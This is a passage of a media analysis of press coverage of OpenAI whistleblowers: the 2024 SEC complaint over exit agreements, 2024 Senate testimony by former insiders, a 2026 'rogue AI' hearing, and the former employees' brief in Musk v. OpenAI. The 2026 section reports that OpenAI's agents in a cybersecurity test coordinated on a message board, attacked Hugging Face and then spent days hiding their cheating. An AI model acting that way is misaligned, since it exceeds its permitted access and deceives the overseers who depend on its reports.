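The complainants went to the SEC even though OpenAI's shares did not trade on any stock exchange. Private companies also sell stakes to investors and can mislead them. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars from investors and had arranged for staff to sell their equity to outside buyers. An employee might therefore know of a securities violation there, and the SEC's rule applies to anyone who impedes a report of one.

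The SEC had used the rule against a private company less than a year earlier. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced settled charges against Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, which had made some departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2023) noted that the SEC had not often charged a private company under the rule, so the case was a limited precedent.

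#### Reports about dangerous AI

The rule protects reports of possible securities law violations, and a dangerous AI model is not in itself a securities violation. A report about such a model would qualify if, for example, OpenAI had falsely told investors that it had tested the model thoroughly. An employee who only thought the company was moving too fast would have nothing to report under this rule.

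Kohn tried to connect the two subjects through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed federal agencies to reduce the risks from AI. He argued that the order required the SEC to enforce the rule against AI companies. The order gave the SEC a reason to prioritize these cases, but it did not make unsafe AI a securities offence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed that argument but did not change the rule.

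Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports that the firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act and a provision against obstructing justice. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported wrongdoing to federal authorities. Reporters could not check his claim without the contracts.

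### How the press reported the complaint

The complainants were anonymous, so reporters had to give readers other reasons to take the story seriously. The Washington Post interviewed one whistleblower, who said the contracts sent the message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators". This is the whistleblower's interpretation of the contracts, and it adds no facts that readers can check.

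Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) published the full letter, which was more useful because readers could compare Kohn's argument with the rule and with earlier cases. They could not check the wording of the contracts he described, but Vox had published some of OpenAI's exit paperwork in May, which made his account more plausible.

The complainants would not be named, but Senator Grassley spoke on the record. The Post, AP, Reuters, Law360 and Business Insider all printed the same statement from him, that OpenAI's policies "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers. His statement did not corroborate the facts in the complaint, though a reader could easily have taken it as confirmation from a second source. Grassley had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI, and the evidence he cited was the same letter that his office had given to the reporters.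 His support did show that a senior senator found the complaint credible.

#### "Illegally"

The three most widely read reports handled the accusation of illegality differently. The Washington Post wrote in its headline that OpenAI "illegally barred" its staff, and only the last two words, "whistleblowers say", show that this was an accusation. Another version of the headline, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), has the same structure. The article properly attributes the charge throughout, but someone who skimmed the headline could have thought that a court or regulator had ruled against OpenAI.

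The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* opens by reporting that the whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate "whether" OpenAI illegally restricted its workers, which makes clear that the question is open.

Reuters left out "illegally" and wrote of "allegedly restrictive" agreements, a phrase the Post also used in its subheading. "Allegedly" here casts doubt on whether OpenAI's agreements had been restrictive, which nobody seriously disputed after Sam Altman's apology in May. The dispute was over whether they broke the law.

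#### AI danger or employment contracts

The Washington Post focused on the dangers of AI. It opened with the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI had stopped staff from warning regulators about "the grave risks its technology may pose to humanity". It then mentioned its report from the day before on hurried safety testing at the company. Together, the two stories suggest that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety and had used contracts to hide it. That may be true, but the Post, AP and Reuters did not describe any employee whom a contract had kept from reporting a particular danger.

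AP also mentioned the risks of AI in its opening sentence, but only as something workers might have wanted to discuss. Reuters opened with the contracts and mentioned general concerns about AI safety only at the end.

The legal press paid the least attention to the dangers of AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) presented the matter as a possible breach of a whistleblower rule. Nicodemus (2024), in Compliance Week, wrote only that the language in OpenAI's agreements "could violate" the law. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) used "allegedly" and said it was unclear whether the agreements were still in effect. It mentioned extinction only as a detail from one of Kohn's footnotes, which cites a warning that Altman himself had signed.

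Law360 and Legal Dive published drier reports than the Post, AP and Reuters, but gave readers a better idea of what was at stake for OpenAI by including recent fines for comparison, which the general reports did not. Law360's examples included $18 million for a unit of JPMorgan Chase, and Legal Dive mentioned $10 million for the investment firm D.E. Shaw.

The emphasis on danger came from the whistleblowers' lawyers as well as the Post. In its press release, KKC said that "restrictive and illegal" contracts blocked employees from raising concerns about AI safety, and listed four "documented violations". In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn Attorney for Confidential AI Whistleblower*, Kohn (2024) warned that without information from whistleblowers the government risked "catastrophic disaster". Kohn was arguing for his clients. He stated as fact what the SEC had yet to decide, and he had good reason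 to connect a technical dispute over contracts to a subject that frightened people. Whistleblower Network News, which advertises Kohn's book, repeated much of the press release as a news story.

### OpenAI's reply

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She said OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI did not immediately respond to AP, Reuters or Law360.

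Wong's statement addressed at most the first of the four allegations. She did not say whether OpenAI's contracts had required staff to get consent before reporting to the government, or to give up awards. A policy that allows reports may not be much of a defence if a contract discourages them. The SEC penalised Monolith over the clause on awards in its separation agreements, even though the agreements included standard wording to protect the right to go to the authorities.

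OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 31 July, in Jason Kwon's letter to the five senators. He said the company had opened its anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", in March 2024, and had sent staff a further message and updated the relevant documents in July. The complaint may have prompted that update, or OpenAI may just have been finishing work it began in May.

### The letters from Congress

Grassley wrote to Altman the next day. Grassley (2024) said that his staff had already spoken to OpenAI's twice in July and asked for records. He now put three questions, with a deadline of 15 August:

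- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and if so, could he have copies of the new versions?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and what had the company decided in each case?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question was the best test of the complaint that anyone proposed in public. If OpenAI had records of such requests, they would show that the consent clause existed and that staff took it seriously. A lack of requests would be harder to interpret, because the clause might have made staff too afraid to ask. An answer to the third question might have revealed whether the SEC was investigating. OpenAI does not appear to have answered either question publicly.

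On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a much longer letter, which is on Warren's Senate website. They repeated Kohn's four allegations and asked how OpenAI would end the "code of silence" he had described. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many of these had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone for making one.

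The complaint was about four contract clauses, but much of the letter criticised OpenAI's management more generally. Warren and Trahan asked for every case in which a product had bypassed safety procedures, and for details of Altman's conflicts of interest. They mentioned his 7.6 per cent stake in Reddit, which had sold data to OpenAI, and his investment in a company from which OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips.

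Warren and Trahan wrote that the signatories of the June open letter had announced that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words come from Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation email, which The New York Times had quoted in its article about the letter, and do not appear in the letter itself. Warren and Trahan thus attributed Kokotajlo's judgement to the whole group, including people who had signed for other reasons.

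The politicians and the newspapers also relied on one another. Grassley's office gave the Post the letter, the Post quoted Grassley, and Grassley then cited the Post's article and its headline in his own letter to Altman. Warren and Trahan cited the copy of Kohn's letter on the Post's website. By mid-August, a major newspaper, two wire services and members of both parties were taking the allegations seriously, all working from the same seven-page letter.

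### No public action by the SEC

As of early December 2026, the SEC has announced no charge, settlement or other action against OpenAI over these agreements. It told reporters in July 2024 that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agency had responded to the complaint, which could mean anything from an acknowledgement to a request for an interview. The newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and this is still not publicly known. No outlet appears to have reported since then what became of the complaint.

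The SEC has continued to enforce the rule. In September 2024 it settled with seven companies over similar agreements for a total of more than $3 million, according to the National Law Review. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in a case that involved its separation agreements and, according to the National Law Review, weaknesses in its investment models.

The most relevant case came in May 2026, after a change of president and of SEC chair, when the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 for requiring departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the SEC brought the case whether or not Foot Locker had ever enforced the clause, and that the company had removed it before hearing from the agency. OpenAI could make similar points in its defence, but the Foot Locker case suggests that they would not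 be enough. The SEC's silence about OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that Kohn was wrong about the law. The agency may have found the contracts less damning than he claimed or decided that it had better uses for its staff. It may also not have finished, since it generally has five years to seek a penalty.

A penalty might also be small. *SEC Enforcement (2026)*, on a website for corporate lawyers, reports that about 148 Foot Locker employees signed agreements, so the company paid around $1,000 for each. At that rate, a penalty for the 500 or more exit agreements that OpenAI staff may have signed would be about half a million dollars, which is very little for a company that Fortune (2026) values at $852 billion. It would also be too little for the complainants to receive an award. This is only a rough guide, because the SEC sometimes seeks far more, as it did from D.E. Shaw and JPMorgan.

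Anonymity probably made it easier for the press to drop the story. Reporters could not ask a complainant on the first anniversary whether the SEC had been in touch, or ask for comment when OpenAI was next in the news. Members of Congress faced the same difficulty, and Grassley had been able to ask only about contracts and totals. By contrast, when 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman in October 2026 about the three safety researchers he had dismissed, they could name all three and ask what each had shared and with whom (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

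OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may eventually show how the SEC responded to the complaint. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the company's filings carefully, but they were concerned about Altman's investments, not the contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). OpenAI filed its first papers confidentially in June. Before it can sell shares, it must publish a prospectus describing any legal proceedings that matter to investors. The prospectus might mention an SEC investigation of these agreements, unless OpenAI's lawyers decide that it is too minor to include.

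## Testimony to the Senate in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked for AI companies or helped to govern them testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, at a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". They criticised the industry under their own names, whereas the whistleblowers whose complaint to the SEC had become known two months earlier had not made their names public.

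Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing. He and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had drafted a framework for regulating AI and wanted support for it. This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office. Sam Altman and other executives had testified at earlier ones. Hawley said the executives always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying, and he hoped people who had been inside the companies would help test their promises.

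### Four witnesses under oath

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. He also signed the right-to-warn letter. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, served from 2021 until November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI, but was never an OpenAI employee. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and Google, and David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, until 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives Mitchell's title as former Google scientist, though by then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and was testifying in a personal capacity.

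*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published on the website Tech Policy Press, records the whole exchange. It shows that Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses. A witness who knowingly lied about something material therefore risked prosecution for perjury, though prosecutors rarely bring such cases over testimony to Congress.

Blumenthal told the witnesses that they had all left AI companies over concerns about safety. That description fitted Saunders but was too simple for the others. Toner had left the board after its failed attempt to remove Altman, and Google had fired Mitchell in 2021.

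### What Saunders saw, judged and predicted

Saunders moved quickly between facts, opinions and predictions in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), and added more of each when senators questioned him.

| What Saunders told the senators | Kind of statement | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| For long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's best models | First-hand observation | OpenAI's security records, or other engineers |
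| Departing staff would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company | First-hand observation | The contracts that Vox had published in May |
| OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do | First-hand observation, without an example | Launch plans and testers' schedules |
| OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour | Judgement | Agreement on what counts as rigorous |
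| OpenAI would probably not be ready in time | Judgement | Agreement on what "ready" means, and on how much time there is |
| Someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years | Forecast | Only the arrival of AGI |

Saunders's most serious factual claim was about security flaws. He said the flaws would have allowed people to "bypass access controls" and take the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had done so, and he did not give dates, describe the flaws or say whether OpenAI had fixed them. But if hundreds of engineers could have exploited the flaws, some of them probably knew, and a reporter could have looked for a second witness, although the engineers' confidentiality agreements would have made that harder.

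Some of Saunders's testimony sounds first-hand but was only partly so, or not at all. He told the senators that the superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He could have seen the struggle himself, but he left OpenAI about three months before the leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, did. He also warned that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 only a few days before the hearing, so he was presumably relying on what the company had published, which made the claim easy to check but meant that his time at OpenAI added little to it.

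Saunders's forecast became more modest over the afternoon. In his prepared statement he called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, though he said significant gaps remained. Just before the end, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more, and that it would probably take longer. The two statements are not exactly comparable, since a catastrophically dangerous system is not quite the same thing as AGI. Still, "at least a 10% chance" gives a much better idea of his view than "as little as three years", which a reader could easily take for his best guess.

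His doubt that OpenAI would be ready in time also depended partly on this forecast, since a company that would not be ready for AGI in three years might be ready in 20. He thought the company should prepare for the short timeline even if it was unlikely, and said he had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not do so.

Saunders attached the full text of the right-to-warn letter to his written testimony. Blumenthal had all the written testimony entered into the hearing record, so the letter became part of the Senate's official record three months after its publication. This did not give it more weight as evidence, because the other 12 signatories had not sworn to its contents.

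### Toner's account of OpenAI's board

Toner was more careful than Saunders to say whose views she was giving. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that many people at the leading companies thought human-level AI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare. To show that insiders also feared the technology, she quoted public remarks by Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei.

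Blumenthal used the same numbers less carefully, saying in his opening speech that "one to three years" was the latest prediction before the committee. Toner had given that range as the shortest estimate among people she did not name.

Her most personal claim was that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". This is a judgement, though one that she was unusually well placed to make. Blumenthal said he respected the limits on what she could discuss and asked what she had had in mind. She gave two examples, and said that the press had already reported on both kinds of incident:

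- Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, a body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate on safety.
- OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before a Google event, and people inside the company worried that it had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

The GPT-4o launch took place after Toner had left the board, so she knew of it only through news reports and contacts. The release in India took place while she was a director, and Microsoft had disputed Daniel Kokotajlo's account of it in June. Toner later called the release a "breach" by Microsoft and treated the matter as settled. No senator asked whether she was confirming the account from what she had learned on the board or repeating news reports.

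### What the senators' questions added

Reporters can ask hard questions too, and a good interviewer has more than the five minutes each senator gets. But a witness at a hearing answers under oath, and the public can read or watch the whole answer, including the parts a reporter would have cut.

The best example was an exchange in which Hawley read Toner part of Altman's earlier testimony to the subcommittee. Altman had said that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems and tested them extensively before release. Hawley asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that it could be an accurate description, but that the question was how much safety work was enough and who decided. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before launch and be told to make it as good as possible. In both cases, the company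 could truthfully say that its safety team had worked on the product.

This was a significant concession from someone who had voted to dismiss Altman. It also improved her criticism, because she was no longer accusing him of telling the Senate something false. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said it depended on how fast the research moved. She was seriously concerned if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat less so if they were wrong.

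Hawley had less success when he asked Toner to elaborate on a more damaging allegation, her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She said she would as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She named the deployment safety board as one of the processes she had meant but did not say what Altman had told the directors about it, so her answer gave reporters little help in checking the allegation.

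Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded staff for safety work or for speed. Saunders said that OpenAI had a goal of "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. He also said the company promised customers release dates and then fitted the safety work around them. Neither point was in his written testimony. Harris said an acquaintance at Facebook had told him that they never joined teams like his, because the most such a team could achieve was that nothing bad happened, which is hard to put in a performance review.

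The senators also did not ask Saunders about the security flaws, including when they existed, whether he had reported them and whether OpenAI had fixed them. Several senators had their own legislation in mind. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked how licensing and labels on AI content would work, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota talked about fake election videos and payment for journalists, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy. These were reasonable subjects for a hearing on regulation, but they did not test what the insiders had said about their former companies. The senators were friendly to the witnesses and praised their courage, and none of them put OpenAI's side of the argument to the witnesses at any length.

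#### Risks that break no law

The witnesses also discussed the right-to-warn letter's complaint that whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. Toner said an employee with a safety concern would have to guess whether it was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC. Saunders asked for protection that also covered reports of harm or risk to society, and for a named government contact who would understand the problem. Mitchell said a potential whistleblower was alone against a rich company's lawyers, and that companies should explain the rules to staff when they joined.

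*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) by someone who attended the hearing, put whistleblower protection first among its recommendations. A week after the hearing, Whistleblower Network News published *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), which also emphasised whistleblower protection and whose opening shares much of its wording with the Princeton post.

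### What reporters took from the hearing

The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* put Saunders's forecast in its headline. The article began with the companies' security practices and did not mention AGI until the fourth paragraph, where it fairly included his remark about the remaining gaps. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* paired the fear of AGI with Congress's failure to pass a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) began with the need for government oversight, which suits an outlet that covers communications policy.

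Saunders's forecast made the most striking headline, but his oath and his experience at OpenAI gave it less credibility than they gave the rest of his testimony. Neither The Decoder nor TechTarget printed his later estimate of at least 10 per cent, or his view that it would probably take longer. A reporter who worked from the prepared statements would have missed both.

Both headlines also made AGI look like the main concern of the hearing, although the witnesses disagreed about how much it mattered. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for AI to have human-level intelligence, and thought companies might do better to build systems for particular tasks. Harris, who worked on fake videos and bias, told Blumenthal that when AGI arrived might not matter much, because the same laws would help with both present and future harms.

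#### Quotations that lost something

All three outlets reported the security claim, but not equally well. The Decoder quoted the sentence in full. TechTarget paraphrased it, saying only that "employees" could have stolen the models. Broadband Breakfast quoted Saunders as saying that the flaws "would have allowed me (...) to bypass access controls", omitting the words "or hundreds of other engineers". A flaw that one trusted researcher could exploit is a much smaller problem than one open to hundreds of people, so the cut removed the most alarming part of the claim. It also removed the clue that there were other possible witnesses.

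TechTarget cut the timelines from a quotation from Toner without marking the omission. She had said that many people at the companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three, and that many of the same people feared the result. The cut did not change her meaning, but readers did not learn that most of the insiders she described expected a longer wait than the one Saunders had called plausible.

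The Decoder left out more of what Toner had said. It reported her view that companies could not fully account for the public interest if they alone made the detailed decisions about safety. This came from her answer to Hawley about Altman's testimony, but the article omitted the start of that answer, where she agreed that Altman's description could be accurate. It also reported that the witnesses had "unanimously" called for six measures, which closely follow the six in Toner's statement, in the same order. The other witnesses supported several of these and had similar ideas of their own, but they did not agree on a joint programme.

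#### OpenAI's side

Neither The Decoder nor TechTarget printed a response from OpenAI to the testimony or mentioned asking for one. The Decoder quoted the company's statement that it had taken "no shortcuts in our safety process", but this was an earlier reply to a Washington Post report on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. It did not address what Saunders said about stolen models or release dates. The Decoder also gave useful background by mentioning OpenAI's new safety committee and its agreement to give a government institute access to new models. TechTarget offered less, and the closest its article came to the company's position was Saunders's prediction that "OpenAI will say they are improving".

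OpenAI may have preferred not to draw attention to the hearing. But the security claim was specific enough for reporters to ask the company a simple question about it, and readers would have learned something from either a denial or a refusal to comment.

#### The large news organisations

A search found no report on the hearing by The New York Times, The Washington Post, Reuters or the Associated Press. Old wire stories are hard to find, and the search may have missed a short item or a newsletter mention by any of the four. The hearing was easy to follow on the day, since NTD's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee's Hearing on Insiders' Perspectives of AI* (2024) advertised a live stream and the committee published the written testimony.

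If the search is a fair guide, the largest newsrooms gave less attention to Saunders and Toner, two former OpenAI insiders who testified by name and under oath, than to the anonymous complainants in July, when the Post, Reuters and AP all covered a lawyer's letter. The letter had some advantages as news, because it accused OpenAI of breaking the law, it was leaked, and the Post had it first. Saunders and Toner had both criticised the company earlier in the year, and by September a Senate hearing on AI was no longer unusual. Newsrooms probably cared more about whether an accusation was new than about whether it was made under oath.

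### The September 2026 hearing on rogue AI

A short search found no testimony to Congress by former lab staff in 2025. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a different panel, the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chaired by then. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing was about attacks by AI agents. Senators were responding to an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

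In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) spoke mostly about the industry's future and only briefly recalled his reasons for resigning from OpenAI more than two years earlier. He put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. If they did, he argued, people would be like the board of directors of a company whose workers were all AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He also said that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, though by then he was speaking as an outside expert and could not have known this from his own work at OpenAI.

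Reporters treated Kokotajlo as one expert among several. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, began with a new lawsuit against OpenAI over the hack, then turned to Hawley's argument that companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Liu gave Kokotajlo's testimony one paragraph, about his picture of AIs in charge of making other AIs, and gave more space to Chris Painter, the president of METR. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in the attack, and the agents then spent days trying to hide their cheating.

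Other coverage also focused on the policy and the incident. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) began with Hawley's break from much of his party over regulation. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, introduced the witnesses as researchers and legal experts. The break-in had already received a lot of attention, and *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026), a cartoonist's account of the hearing, links to reports on the break-in by The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News.

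The Senate held the September 2024 hearing because of the witnesses' inside experience, and Saunders had to ask senators to take seriously a danger that most of them could not see. By 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged an incident that people who had never worked there could describe in detail, so a former employee's account was less necessary, at least for establishing that something had gone wrong.

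OpenAI's absence was also more noticeable the second time. Near the top of the article, Liu reported Hawley's statement that Altman had declined his invitation to testify. Liu also reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the break-in was serious. The article contained no reply to Kokotajlo.

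## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI, and the 2026 trial

In April 2025, seven months after he testified to the Senate, William Saunders and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to consider their objections to the company's restructuring. Filing in that case gave them a chance to persuade a judge, but it also tied their argument to a public feud between Musk and Sam Altman.

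Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it. Musk had sued earlier that year, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and its investor Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The defendants denied this, and OpenAI said Musk was trying to slow down a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial because,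 as Fortune (2025) reported, Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered to bring the trial forward.

### The argument and the inside facts

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had represented the right-to-warn group, filed the brief on 11 April. All twelve former employees gave their names. Four, Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the right-to-warn letter by name. The others were Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Steven Adler, Jeffrey Wu, Gretchen Krueger, Neil Chowdhury, Girish Sastry and Richard Ngo. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to the Fortune article *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

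The former employees argued that the nonprofit had to keep control of the business, partly because of a promise in OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. That could cost investors a fortune. A nonprofit can keep such a promise because it has no shareholders, but a company controlled by shareholders would have good reason to keep competing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit* quotes the brief's warning that such a company might "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

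The twelve former employees added what they had seen at work to an argument that anyone who had read the charter could have made. They said executives had repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was essential, and had used it to recruit people who worried about AI safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) describes a company-wide meeting in late 2020 at which, according to the brief, Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety ahead of short-term financial gain.

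A reporter could have checked this account fairly easily, because many other people must have been at the meeting. The account also fits what Altman told the Senate in May 2023, that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". So OpenAI's leaders almost certainly said such things. It is harder to tell whether they had promised never to change the structure, and OpenAI later argued at trial that nobody had.

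#### Markov's declaration

Markov, by then a researcher at Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration that was much more personal. He wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit agreements.

Markov based this on events that were already public. Altman had denied knowing about the threat to departing employees' equity, and documents with his signature then surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman had lied and was therefore probably lying about other things, including his commitment to the charter. Markov called the charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

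The documents make Altman's denial hard to believe, but they do not show that he was lying about the charter. An executive might lie about an embarrassing contract and still mean what he says about the company's mission. Neither Goldman nor The Decoder reported that Markov had heard Altman say anything in private that would show whether he meant it. "Low integrity" is an opinion, so the threat of prosecution for perjury does little to make it more credible.

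Markov told Goldman that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity. That is good evidence that he was sincere. He also worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Goldman did not report whether he held equity there too.

### Backing Musk or opposing the restructuring

The twelve former employees said that OpenAI's plan was wrong and that the court should let Musk's case against it continue. News outlets had to decide which point to put first.

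Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) presented the brief as support for Musk, as did NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*, a CNBC report. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) presented it as opposition to the restructuring. TechCrunch's headline, reproduced in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition*, also emphasized the restructuring, but TechCrunch described the brief in its first sentence as "in support of Elon Musk".

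Markov objected to the emphasis on Musk, writing on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that the nonprofit needed to keep control for the sake of the public. But Reuters and CNBC described the brief's legal position correctly. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from later that month, gives the brief's full title in a footnote. The title describes the brief as supporting the plaintiffs' opposition to the defendants' motions to dismiss, and Musk was the lead plaintiff. The former employees could support his side of a legal argument without supporting him, but a headline that they "back Musk's lawsuit" does not make this distinction, and many readers would already have had strong feelings about Musk.

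Bloomberg's headline was closer to the signatories' own account of their aim. The article described them less accurately, as "data scientists and technicians", which suggests they had no special reason to think about safety or governance.

Goldman's headline in Fortune said that the twelve had asked to be heard, and it correctly attributed the description of Altman as a "person of low integrity" to one of them. The Decoder's headline said that "former OpenAI employees" accused Altman of misleading them, although only Markov's declaration accused him of lying. Reuters and CNBC reported the group's views on the restructuring but did not mention the declaration.

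Firstpost's headline wrongly said that the former employees had filed a lawsuit, though the article correctly said that they had submitted a proposed amicus brief. Some other outlets were less clear that the brief was only proposed. Reuters wrote that the group had "filed a legal brief", and The Decoder wrote that it had submitted one. Goldman and CNBC explained that the group had asked for permission to file, and Goldman added that the judge could consider the brief only if she accepted it.

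#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave several outlets much the same statement. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation like xAI and like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The twelve had said that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, and the statement did not deny the loss of control. Reuters' *OpenAI restructure* (2025) gave the company's better argument, which was that it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit was in charge, and that the nonprofit would own an increasingly valuable stake.

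OpenAI could make the remark about Anthropic only because the critics had given their names. The remark hints at a conflict of interest and at hypocrisy, since people who worked for one public benefit corporation were objecting to another. The first point is partly fair. Not for Private Gain answers the second in the footnote that cites the brief, arguing that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly, but that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had benefited from doing so. OpenAI did not comment directly on Markov's accusation against Altman.

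### Why the judge refused the brief

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected the former employees' proposed brief in three sentences of a footnote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues in the motions.

The former employees' main qualification was that they knew the facts, but the judge did not need evidence of the facts at this stage. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. When a judge considers such a request, she generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If Musk alleged that OpenAI's leaders had promised him a permanent nonprofit, she already had to assume that they had, so twelve people's accounts of what Altman told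 staff in 2020 could not add to his case on that point.

What they knew was also only loosely related to Musk's case. Musk had to show what the founders had promised him and that he had relied on it when he gave his money. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his false advertising claim because he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before it published the statement he complained about, and because he had helped write the statement. What Altman said at a staff meeting in 2020 could not have influenced his donations either.

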